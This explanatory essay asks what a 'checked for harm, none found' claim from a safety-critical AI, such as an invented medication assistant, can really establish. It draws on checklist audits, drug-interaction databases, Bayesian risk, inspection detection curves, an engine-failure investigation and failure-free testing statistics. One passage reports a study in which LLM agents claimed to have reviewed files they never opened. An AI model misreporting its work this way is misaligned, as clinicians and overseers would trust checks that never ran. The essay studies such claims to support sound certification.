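# Can a safety-critical AI system be certified as having checked for harm?

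## What "checked for harm, none found" claims

A safety-critical system, such as railway signals or aircraft controls, is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. AI now does this kind of work too, including steering cars, adjusting power grids and proposing drug doses. Before such a system goes into use, an authorised body may have to certify it by formally stating that the system, or the process behind it, meets certain written requirements. Some AI systems also run their own harm check, which examines a proposed action for specified harms and returns "found", "none found" or "cannot tell". "None found" is awkward for a certifier because there is no reported harm to inspect.

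In an invented example, a hospital uses a medication assistant, an AI program that reads patients' records and proposes prescriptions. A 74-year-old woman arrives with an infection. She already takes five medicines and her kidneys work poorly. The assistant proposes an antibiotic and a dose, and adds, "Checked for harmful interactions, none found." A physician has a few seconds to decide whether to sign the prescription.

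The message makes three claims:

- The check ran, on this dose and on this patient's medicines.
- The check would probably have found a harmful interaction had there been one.
- The dose will do no harm.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the program did look up the antibiotic against each of the five medicines, but the hospital's list of interactions lacks the one pair that matters. The check ran but could not have found the harm. Now suppose the list is good and the look-up catches 95 of every 100 harmful combinations. This patient's combination may be among the other five, so the patient could be injured even though the check ran and usually works.

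The dose may also be harmless even though nothing checked it. If most proposed doses are harmless, a program that always printed "none found" without looking anything up would be right most of the time. A run of healthy patients is therefore poor evidence that a system checked for harm.

### Whether the check ran

Even without AI, hospitals can record safety checks that staff did not do. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre with the patients' electronic records. A nurse there ticks off the surgical safety checklist on a screen. The records showed that staff completed 89% of the items on average, but the video showed 47%. The video standard was strict, since an item counted only if somebody spoke about it at the right time. Silently reading a patient's wristband, for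 example, did not count. That probably explains part of the gap, but it explains less of the discrepancy in the checklist's closing phase, which the records show in 93% of the operations and the team skipped in nine of the 45.

An antibiotic checklist used in nine Dutch hospitals is a closer match for the invented ward. In *The antibiotic checklist*, van Daalen, Hulscher and colleagues (2018) compared 7,881 ticked answers with the patients' files. In 20.7% of them the physician had ticked "yes" and the file showed otherwise; the opposite error made up 3.3%. For the item on adapting the dose to kidney function, 223 answers (19.3%) were false yeses. In 161 of those cases the patient needed no adjustment, and the physician may have ticked "yes" to mean "I thought about the kidneys". In the other 62 the patient needed an adjustment and did not get it. The word "checked" in the assistant's message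 is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the program queried a database, or only that interactions came up while it was composing its answer.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a program that places a language model, software that generates text, in a control loop with tools, stored information and permissions, so that its output can query a database or change a record. The agent's transcript records every tool call, result and message. The medication assistant could well be such an agent, and agents' reports do sometimes differ from their transcripts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found agents claiming to have reviewed files they had never opened.

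A check is asserted if the only evidence for it is the statement of the system or operator that supposedly did it, and verified if independent evidence shows that it ran on the action in question. Zhu and Cai similarly reserve "verifiable" for results that people can check using evidence outside the model's own narrative. If the hospital's database server logged five queries for this patient at 14:05, the physician has a verified check, though that check may still have missed the harm. If all she has is the assistant's sentence, she has an asserted check, however detailed the sentence is.

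### Whether it would have found anything

A check's detection probability is the chance that it finds a harm of a stated kind when that harm is present. Testers can estimate it by planting harms and counting how many the check catches, as American hospitals do with their prescribing software. In the Leapfrog Group's test, a hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live record system, and a prescriber orders medicines for them, including some dangerous ones. The score is the share of unsafe orders that set off the right warning.

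Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, ran this test on a commercial drug-checking product with every alert switched on, and compared the result with those of 358 hospitals that had installed the same product. As built, it scored 94%. In the hospitals the average was 61.1% in 2017 and had risen to 68.8% by 2019. The results by type of order, from 2018, show how much the overall score hides:

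| Type of test order | Product as built | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Two drugs that interact | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug unsuited to the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsuited to the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Wrong route of administration | 50% | 95.3% |
| Orders that could kill | 100% | 81.2% |

In every row, including fatal orders, individual hospitals scored from 0% to 100%. The brand of record system accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in overall scores, and Co and colleagues attributed the differences to how each hospital had configured the product, including which alerts it chose to use. Two of the five authors work for the product's maker, which has an interest in that explanation. But whatever the cause, hospitals running the same product did score differently on the test.

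Even if a vendor truthfully states that its check finds 94% of unsafe orders, the invented patient's physician would not know what the check finds on her ward. A single overall percentage would not be enough either. The check might catch nearly every pair of interacting drugs on a ward but almost no doses that are wrong for a patient's age, and the message "none found" would look the same in both cases.

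### Whether a negative can be proved

"The dose will do no harm" is a negative claim, a claim that something is absent. Made about the assistant as a whole, it covers every dose the assistant might propose within its scope, meaning the harms, operating conditions and system version that the check or certificate covers. In logical notation:

∀x (InScope(x) → ¬Harmful(x))

The claim is that no dose in scope is harmful. A single harmful dose in scope would refute it, but proving it from outcomes would require checking every dose in scope, including those nobody has prescribed yet. Even ten thousand doses without harm would not prove that the next one is harmless.

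Negatives can be proved, as Steven Hales argues in *You Can Prove a Negative*, an essay for the Skeptics Society. Putting two "nots" in front of any provable statement turns it into a negative, so if positive statements have proofs, negative ones do too. Hales thinks the common belief that negatives can't be proved comes from noticing a limit on induction, the kind of reasoning that goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. Induction makes a conclusion probable but never certain, and this applies equally to positive claims. "All swans are white" looked well supported until Europeans saw the black swans of Australia.

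Some negatives are easy to prove. *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?*, from a logic course at UT Austin, proves "not all birds can fly" with a single example, a baby emu. Its hard case is "there is no life in the universe except on Earth". Proving that would require either examining the entire universe with foolproof techniques or reasoning from a model of the universe exact enough to be trusted.

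The same wording in the invented message can make a negative claim that is easy to verify or one that is hard to verify. Suppose the hospital's list holds 400 interacting pairs. Anyone can verify "None of this patient's combinations is on the list" by looking, because the list is finite, and a second person can repeat the check. There is no such list for "This dose will do no harm of any kind." That claim also rules out harm from interactions that no pharmacologist has described, from an allergy missing from the record, and from a dose too high for her kidneys, which a search for interactions would not examine at all.

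Even a result of "no known interaction" depends on which reference the program uses. In *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*, Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) merged three references that clinicians use in Britain, France and the United States. Of the 121,351 interacting pairs listed, only 5.74% appeared in all three references, and 78% appeared in just one. The references disagree partly because they cover different drugs, but even among drugs that all three cover, only 15.59% of the pairs appeared in all three. Pairs rated critical were more likely to appear in several references, and a longer list is not necessarily better, since theoretical interactions far outnumber those that hurt patients. Still, the same patient on the same medicines could get "none found" from one reference and a warning from another, even when both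 programs work as designed.

Hales gives an argument against unicorns that shows how the assistant's three claims fit together. If unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record. There is none, so they never existed. The argument is valid, and only its first premise is hard to establish. For the medication assistant, the matching premise is the claim about detection, that the check would have revealed a harmful interaction if there had been one. Finding nothing is evidence only if the check ran. If the detection claim is only probably true, or true only for interactions on a certain list, the same limit applies to the conclusion.

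### What counts as harm, and what counts as safe

So far "harm" has meant whatever a physician would want to avoid, but safety standards define it more exactly. ISO and IEC are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. Their guide for people who write safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. Causal definitions of harm deal with how to separate an injury that the drug caused from one that the illness would have caused anyway.

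The probability in that definition covers how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. On the ward, these would be whether the patient takes both drugs, whether they interact in her body, and whether a nurse notices the bleeding in time. A harm check that looks up pairs of drugs addresses only the interaction. The definition also gives no formula for combining probability with severity, so it does not determine whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of a rash is a greater risk than a one-in-a-million chance of death.

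The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, while vehicle standards use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk". Under any of these wordings, something safe can still cause harm. A chemotherapy dose that makes a patient's hair fall out does harm, but her doctors may still regard it as acceptably safe. ISO/IEC acknowledge that the public understands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives where they add nothing, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

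This changes what a certifier has to establish. Almost no drug, car or power station could be shown to cause "no harm of any kind". "No intolerable risk" is a weaker, more realistic claim that allows for residual risk, the risk that remains after all the protective measures. It also requires somebody with the authority to decide that the risk is acceptable. Tests and records can help to estimate the size of the risk, but no harm check can supply that decision.

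### One dose, or every dose

Engineers divide the evidence for a system into verification and validation. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering guidance, distinguishes them by whether the product was done right and whether the right product was done. Verification shows that the system meets every "shall" in its written specification. Validation shows that it does what its users need in the place where they will use it. Some systems pass verification but fail validation, and the medication assistant easily could. If the specification reads "the assistant shall warn of every pair on the list of 400", then 400 test prescriptions can verify it completely. Validation is still needed to show whether those pairs are the ones that injure patients on a ward full of elderly people with failing kidneys, because further tests against the same list cannot show this.

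Bodies that check other organisations' claims use "verification" and "validation" in another sense, which causes confusion. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2024), verification concerns whether a claim based on historical data is true, and validation concerns whether a claim about the future is plausible. An assessor could therefore verify that the assistant queried the database at 14:05, but could at most validate the forecast that the patient will come to no harm. A "verified check" is verified in this sense, meaning that evidence shows something happened.

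It also matters what the claim is about. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in a safety argument as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. In the hospital, the object could be this dose for this woman this afternoon, or the assistant, with all the doses it will ever propose. Suppose that one proposed dose in 10,000 causes serious harm. A hospital might accept that rate if its physicians did worse unaided. At 1,000 doses a day, a patient would be seriously harmed about every ten days. The claim about that patient's dose would be false, even though the claim about the assistant was still true. Similarly, one harmless dose gives almost no evidence about the assistant's safety.

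The two also differ in how long they hold. The validation and verification statements that ISO/IEC describe are normally one-off. They rest on the information available at the time and have no period of validity, and each later assessment starts afresh. That suits a single dose. A certificate for a system has to cover future actions that nobody has examined, and it can do so only if the system remains, in the respects that matter, the one the certifier tested. For manufactured goods, this is a reasonable assumption. NASA, for example, validate the first unit of a design and give later units a simpler acceptance test.

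The assumption is weaker with AI. Many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues point out that this company may update the model without notice, so the hospital cannot freeze the configuration that the certifier assessed. The company could change the model that determines when to query the database and how to interpret the answer, while the assistant's name, screen layout and reassuring sentence all stay the same.

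## What a search that finds nothing shows

A physician who reads "none found" still needs to know how likely the dose is to hurt her patient. She can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. She needs the prior risk, which is the share of such unchecked doses that would do the stated kind of harm, the check's detection probability, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless doses it flags by mistake.

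### The risk after "none found"

Suppose that 2% of the doses the invented medication assistant proposes would cause a harmful interaction, and that its check catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 doses, 200 are harmful. The check catches 180 of them and misses 20. Of the 9,800 harmless doses, it flags 490 and passes 9,310. Physicians therefore read "none found" 9,330 times, and 20 of those doses are harmful, a risk of 0.21%. With p for the prior risk, d for the detection probability and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

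P(harm | none found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

So the message cuts the risk to about a ninth of what it was. If the check caught only 50% of harmful interactions, it would miss 100 of them, and the risk after "none found" would be 1.06%, about half the prior risk. If it caught 22%, the hospital average for age-related orders in Co and colleagues' test, the risk would be 1.65%. The false-alarm rate makes little difference here, since removing all false alarms would only lower the 0.21% risk to 0.20%.

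The false alarm rate (f) does matter when it is close to the detection probability (d). "None found" multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − d)/(1 − f), so if d equals f, the factor is 1 and the result carries no information. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on measuring how well inspections find flaws in engines and airframes, gives an example in which 30 of 10,000 parts are defective. An inspection with 90% detection and 10% false alarms passes 8,976 parts, three of them defective. A coin toss passes 5,000 parts, 15 of them defective, so 99.7% of the parts it passes are sound, but only because 99.7% of all the parts were sound to begin with.

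The remaining risk depends on the check and on the prior, which is the share of proposed doses that are harmful. On a ward where that share was 20%, the 90% check would leave a risk of 2.6%, so a vendor that knows only its check's error rates can't tell a hospital how safe a passed dose is. The prior is often the least certain input. A hospital can estimate it by auditing a sample of ordinary prescriptions, but a new system that proposes new kinds of action has no such record to audit.

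These sums also assume that the check runs every time. Suppose the 90% check runs on only 70% of doses, and the assistant prints "none found" whenever it skips the check. Then 3,000 of the 10,000 doses go unchecked, including 60 harmful ones, and the check misses another 14 of the 140 harmful doses it examines. In total, 74 of the 9,531 "none found" messages are for harmful doses.

| Check | "None found" messages per 10,000 doses | Harmful doses among them | Risk after "none found" |
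|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, always runs | 9,330 | 20 | 0.21% |
| Catches 50%, always runs | 9,410 | 100 | 1.06% |
| Catches 90%, runs 70% of the time | 9,531 | 74 | 0.78% |
| Catches 100%, runs 70% of the time | 9,517 | 60 | 0.63% |
| Never runs | 10,000 | 200 | 2.00% |

Improving the check would not help much. A perfect check that runs on only 70% of doses leaves about three times as much risk as the 90% check run on every dose. A physician who can rely only on the assistant's report faces a risk of 0.78%. Evidence that the check ran on this dose would lower that to 0.21%, and evidence that it didn't would return it to 2%.

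The 0.78% is also based on the assumption that harmful and harmless doses are equally likely to be skipped, so it may be too low. A program that times out on long medicine lists would tend to skip the patients with the most interactions. If it skipped 60% of the harmful doses, but still 30% of all doses, the risk after "none found" would be 1.3%.

### When lack of evidence is evidence

Logic textbooks have traditionally treated "nobody has shown that it is harmful, so it is harmless" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1995) defended many everyday uses of this argument but counted its use in the Salem witchcraft trials among the bad ones. He considered it reasonable when the arguer knows that evidence would have turned up if the unproven claim were true. For example, if a doctor's name isn't on tonight's rota, one can infer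 that she isn't on duty, because the rota names everyone who is.

Walton's *Rules for reasoning from knowledge and lack of knowledge* includes a rule about closure, which is roughly whether a body of knowledge contains everything true about its subject. The rota is closed in this sense, but the hospital's list of interacting drug pairs is not, because two drugs can interact without being listed.

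Researchers who cannot assume closure can still report a negative result honestly. A 2026 pharmacology review, *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, treats "not identified by our search" as the only negative claim a search can support, and attaches a date to it. One earlier paper reporting the supposedly missing measurement would prove the claim wrong. Limiting the claim this way is right when the search's detection probability is unknown, but a search with a measured probability can support a stronger conclusion, as the calculation above shows.

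Not everyone accepts Walton's defence of the argument from ignorance. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) contrasts his view with that of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who insist that the argument is a fallacy. In their theory of discussion, failing to defend a claim never establishes its opposite. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, accepts the form of reasoning but finds Walton's elaborations of it unnecessary and unhelpful. This dispute matters little to a certifier. Once someone states and supports the premise "this check would probably have found the harm", the argument rests on knowledge of the check, whatever logicians call it.

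Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, treats the question as one of degree. Failing to find something is evidence against its existence only if the failure would be less likely if the thing existed than if it didn't. If every fish in a catch is longer than ten inches, this might suggest that the lake has no smaller fish, but not if smaller fish slip through the net. Sober also points out that a fossil intermediate between two species is strong evidence that they share an ancestor, while the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because most organisms leave no fossil that anybody finds. Similarly, when the medication check detects only half of harmful interactions, a "found" result multiplies the odds of harm by ten, whereas "none found" roughly halves them.

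Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that failing to find evidence counts as evidence of absence only when we strongly expected to find some. Geologists who study the distant past rarely expect to find much, yet they argue from absence. Brewer thinks they are right to, because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Bayes' rule doesn't require a high expectation either, since a check with a 50% chance of detecting a harm still lowers the estimated risk when it finds nothing. But a physician signing a prescription needs more than a reason to keep investigating, and it matters to her how much the check lowers the risk.

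Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, complained that medical researchers call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments, as if it had shown that there is none. They cite a trial comparing the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. It had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the researchers considered worthwhile, if that difference existed. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

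By Bayes' rule, that verdict was very weak evidence. By the usual convention, a trial has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a "significant" result when the treatments don't differ. Here the chance of detecting a real difference was about the same, as with the coin toss, so the lack of significance barely changed the odds. Such mistakes can hide bad treatments and delay good ones. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks reached significance, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland note that the trials that looked negative delayed recognition of the drug streptokinase for a long time.

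Some null results are much stronger. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 null results from a single year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average, they gave strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, but the strength varied greatly, and larger trials generally gave stronger evidence. In *A cautionary tale of virus and disease*, a retrovirus specialist discusses a team that tested blinded samples for XMRV, a virus that other researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. The specialist criticises the team for titling its paper "Absence of evidence" when the specialist thought it had found firm evidence of absence.

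### Measuring what an inspection misses

Aircraft engineers face the same problem as physicians when they check metal parts. When an inspector finds no crack in an engine disk, either the disk is sound or he has missed something. He can't learn from ordinary work how often he misses cracks, because nobody knows which of the disks he passed are cracked. Engineers therefore make test pieces with flaws of known size and count how many he finds.

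The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flawed sites if the inspection gives only a hit or a miss, and at least 40 if an instrument also measures the strength of the signal. The test should include at least three times as many unflawed sites, so that inspectors can't do well by guessing and the testers can estimate the false-alarm rate. The test pieces should match real parts in shape, material and surface finish. Testers should pick inspectors at random from everyone eligible, since using only the best one would invalidate the result, and inspectors shouldn't become familiar with the test pieces.

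The result is a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw as a function of its size, a. For hit-or-miss results, engineers often fit this equation:

log[POD(a) / (1 − POD(a))] = β₀ + β₁a

The two β values come from the data. An invented inspection with β₀ = −4, β₁ = 80 and size in inches finds half of all cracks 0.05 inches long, 90% of those about 0.077 inches long and 98% of those 0.1 inches long. The size with a 90% chance of detection is called a90. An estimate of a90 from a limited number of test pieces may be wrong, and the best single estimate is too small about half the time. Engineers therefore report a larger figure, a90/95, calculated so that it would exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. Using more test pieces brings a90/95 closer to the best estimate. A 2023 industry standard, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis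 for Hit/Miss Data*, covers the same kind of analysis.

The purpose is to find the largest crack that the inspection can miss, which matters more for safety than the smallest crack it can find. The inspection still misses one in ten cracks of exactly size a90, so a90/95 is not a guarantee. The curve can also mislead if analysts pool results that don't belong together. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, pooled data from four different disks produced a plausible curve, with an a90/95 of 0.132 inches, that didn't describe any of the four disks.

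A hospital could draw a similar curve for overdoses, with the size of the error on the horizontal axis. A check that catches every tenfold overdose might catch few 30% overdoses, and a 30% overdose could still be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. When a harm has no obvious size, testers have to report a detection probability for each kind of error, as in the prescribing test.

### The crack in the fan hub

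On 6 July 1996, a Delta Air Lines MD-88 with 142 people on board began its takeoff from Pensacola, Florida. At about 40 knots, the fan hub at the front of the left engine broke apart. Pieces of the engine went through the cabin wall, killing two passengers and seriously injuring two others. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Uncontained Engine Failure Delta Air Lines Flight 1288 McDonnell Douglas MD-88, N927DA* (1998), traces the fracture to a fatigue crack that had been growing almost since the hub entered service in 1990.

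Delta had inspected the hub for cracks in October 1995, 1,142 flights before the accident, and passed it. Its staff used fluorescent penetrant inspection, in which an oily dye seeps into any crack and then glows green under ultraviolet light. Investigators worked out from marks on the fracture surface that the crack was about 1.36 inches long at the time of the inspection, including the part inside a bolt hole. According to a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), existing data put the probability of detecting a visible crack of that size above 95%, with more than 95% confidence.

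The NTSB could not establish which step had failed. Water left in the crack would have kept the dye out, and Delta's staff judged by feel whether a part had become hot enough to dry. Handling could have rubbed off the dye. The inspector might have missed that part of the hub after an interruption, or he might have seen a glow there and dismissed it. He could not recall ever finding a crack in a hub of this type, and every suspicious glow he had followed up on these hubs had been a false alarm. His supervisor knew of no cracks found in them at Delta.

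When defects are rare, even a good inspection can produce mostly false alarms. In the Department of Defense's example of 10,000 parts, the good inspection flags 1,024, of which only 27 are defective. False alarms hardly affect the calculated risk that a passed part is defective, but an inspector who sees many of them can come to expect no defects and so become less likely to detect real ones. The same could happen to a physician who sees dozens of pointless drug warnings in a shift.

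One missed crack doesn't prove that the 95% figure was wrong, since even at that rate inspectors would miss one crack in twenty. NTSB names five other engine accidents in which the failed part had undergone dye inspections in service. These show that the miss at Delta wasn't isolated, but they don't give a miss rate, because a list of accidents leaves out the cracks that inspectors caught. A more basic problem is that the 95% applies to an inspection done properly. Researchers studying airframe inspections have proposed adding a background miss rate, independent of crack length, for the times when an inspector doesn't look at the right place. Skipped checks have the same effect in the medication example. If the check runs on 70% of doses, its detection probability can't exceed 70%, however obvious the interaction.

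The NTSB recommended testing inspectors on representative parts, some sound and some with flaws ranging from barely detectable to large. Delta's inspector had passed written and practical exams, but these exams did not measure how well he could find a crack without knowing whether there was one.

### Planted defects in software

Software engineers use a similar test called error seeding. Suppose they plant 50 defects in a program and give it to testers who don't know where the defects are. The testers find 40 of the planted defects and 16 others. They caught 80% of the planted defects, so they probably caught about 80% of the real ones too. That would mean the program started with about 20 real defects and about four are left. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". The share of altered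 copies that fail at least one test shows how sensitive the tests are to that sort of mistake.

Both methods assume that planted defects are about as hard to find as real ones. The Department of Defense requires the same of artificial cracks, warning that unrealistic ones can make a test "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy". Machine-cut notches, for instance, can show whether an eddy-current probe covers the whole part, but not how well it responds to real fatigue cracks. The fictitious patients in the hospital prescribing test are planted defects too. If they carry only textbook drug pairs, a high score is weak evidence that the check would catch an unusual combination in a patient whose record is incomplete. And if the check relies on a language model that has seen the test cases in training, the model may recognise them, just as an inspector may recognise familiar test pieces.

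### Harms nobody listed

People can only plant defects they have thought of. The Pensacola hub had already passed an inspection that missed a defect nobody had anticipated. When Volvo drilled the bolt hole for Pratt & Whitney, the engine's maker, a drill problem overheated the titanium and left a layer of damaged metal. Volvo then treated the hub with a blue etch that makes such damage visible. An inspector noted "manufacturing marks" in the hole, but the hole matched none of the templates for defects that required rejection, so Volvo passed the hub. After the accident, the inspectors got four new templates. The NTSB concluded that other defects may exist that nobody has identified yet.

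For the medication assistant, unlisted harms set a minimum for the remaining risk. Suppose that 2% of doses would do harm, with 1.8 percentage points coming from interactions on the hospital's list and 0.2 from harms that nobody has listed and the check never flags. If the check catches 90% of the listed interactions, the risk after "none found" is 0.41%. Catching all of them would lower the risk to 0.21%, and no further work on listed interactions could reduce it. The vendor might then report 100% detection, and the results from its planted test cases would support that figure.

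Engineers use hazard identification to add hazards to the list before they cause accidents. Its methods mostly consist of asking questions in a fixed order. In a hazard and operability study, which chemical engineers developed for process plants, a team takes each step of a process and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". For the medication assistant, "late" might lead the team to ask what happens if a kidney result arrives after the assistant has chosen a dose. "Other than" might lead it to consider two patients with the same surname. In failure modes and effects analysis, the team instead asks how each component could fail and what would follow. Carmakers working to the standard ISO 21448 also search for hazardous situations that can arise when nothing is broken.

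These methods find hazards that one person working from memory would overlook, but they depend on what the team knows. Pratt & Whitney knew that drilling could damage a hole, but it considered a change of drill insignificant as long as later machining removed at least 0.010 inches of metal. Volvo removed about 0.0185 inches, but the damage was about 0.024 inches deep. An analyst could have listed drilling damage as a hazard, marked it as controlled, and still passed the damaged hub.

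### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

No method can name the harms missing from a list, but a hospital with many incident reports can estimate how often a new kind will turn up. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the technique while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If a collection of N reports contains N₁ kinds of harm that occur exactly once, then:

P(next report is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

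With 40 kinds seen exactly once in 10,000 reports, the chance that the next report is of a new kind is about 0.4%, or one in 250. If we put the 10,000 reports in random order, the last one differs in kind from the other 9,999 only if its kind occurs once in the whole collection, which is true of 40 reports in 10,000. The next report should be about as likely to be new as that last one.

The 0.4% is a share of reports, not of doses. If one dose in 100 leads to a report, about one dose in 25,000 would lead to a report of a new kind. The estimate also doesn't show how many unseen kinds there are or how bad they are, so they could be rashes or deaths.

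The estimate fails badly when the reports don't resemble a random sample of the harms. If a patient's confusion looks like ordinary old age, nobody reports it as a drug effect, and a kind of harm that is never reported can't affect the count. Duplicates can also make the estimate too low. If a nurse, a pharmacist and a doctor each report the same new reaction, it appears three times and no longer counts as a kind seen once. How the reports are sorted matters just as much. A form with 30 fixed categories and a box for "other" will soon have several reports in every category, which makes the estimated chance of something new zero, however many strange cases are filed under "other".

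The estimate also assumes that future reports will come from the same source as past ones. New drugs, a different group of patients, or an update to the assistant can break that assumption. If the vendor replaces the language model, the 10,000 old reports describe a different system, and the hospital has to start counting again.

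## How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Some systems have no harm reports to count. Suppose testers run the medication assistant on n made-up prescriptions, and pharmacists judge that none of the doses it proposes would hurt the patient. The true rate of harmful doses may still be above zero, because a rare fault might not have appeared yet. But the more trials pass without a harmful dose, the lower that rate is likely to be.

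### Three divided by n

If every dose has the same chance p of being harmful, and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would give a run as clean as theirs no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so testers can reject every rate above roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

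Showing that fewer than 1 dose in 10,000 is harmful therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free trials. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, so the testers need 46,000 trials. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these figures for software with safety functions. The assistant might propose 30,000 doses quickly, but the pharmacists would need 2,500 hours to judge them at five minutes each.

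"95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, at most one such test in 20 would find no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being lower. That probability also depends on how likely a low rate was before the test, just as the risk after "none found" depends on the prior.

Requiring a test with no failures also rejects some good systems. An assistant that proposes one harmful dose in 100,000 is ten times better than the claim requires, yet it has a 26% chance of proposing at least one harmful dose in 30,000 trials. Testers can allow for one failure, but then they need about 47,000 trials, and they have to choose that plan in advance. If they switch to it only after seeing a failure, a bad system gets two chances to pass.

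### One failure in a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. Aviation engineers often want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion hours. Showing this by the rule of three takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten.

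Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, six stages of debugging had reduced one program's chance of failing on an input from 98% to 0.08%. At ten inputs a second, the mission target allows a chance of about 3 in 10^15 per input. On the generous assumption that the trend would continue that far, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Across the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

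The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real life, which can work for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is almost no idle time to skip. The medication assistant is closer to the infrequent kind, but Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

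A flight computer might really fail less than once in a billion hours, but its makers would need evidence other than a clean test record to support that claim. Butler and Finelli did not accept that separately written backup programs would solve this problem, since nobody had shown that such programs fail independently.

### Testing for a capability that should be absent

AI developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and often report that they found none. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a one-sided statistical test for such claims. The evaluator sets a threshold success rate p₀, runs n independent trials, and counts the k trials in which the model succeeds at the dangerous task. She assumes that the true success rate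 is at least p₀ and tries to reject that assumption. When k is zero, the test reduces to the rule of three.

They applied such tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the results rested on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. The octreotide trial that Altman and Bland criticised had the same weakness. An evaluator who sees 50 failed attempts, for example, can reject only success rates above about 6%. Even a low rate may not be reassuring, because users can try again. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

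Evaluators can run fewer trials by checking the evidence as it comes in. A sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, such as a 1% success rate (too dangerous) and a 0.1% rate (acceptable). After each trial, evaluators multiply a running score by how many times more likely that result is under the acceptable rate than under the dangerous one. They stop when the score is high enough to accept the model or low enough to reject it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

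With those two rates and 5% limits on both kinds of error, a fixed test needs 628 trials and allows up to two successes. The sequential test accepts a model after 326 trials if it has no successes, and each success adds about 255 trials. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, the sequential test takes about 410 trials on average, roughly a third fewer than the fixed test. No valid test at 95% confidence can reject a 1% rate with fewer than 299 clean trials, because a model with that rate would complete any shorter run without a success more than 5% of the time.

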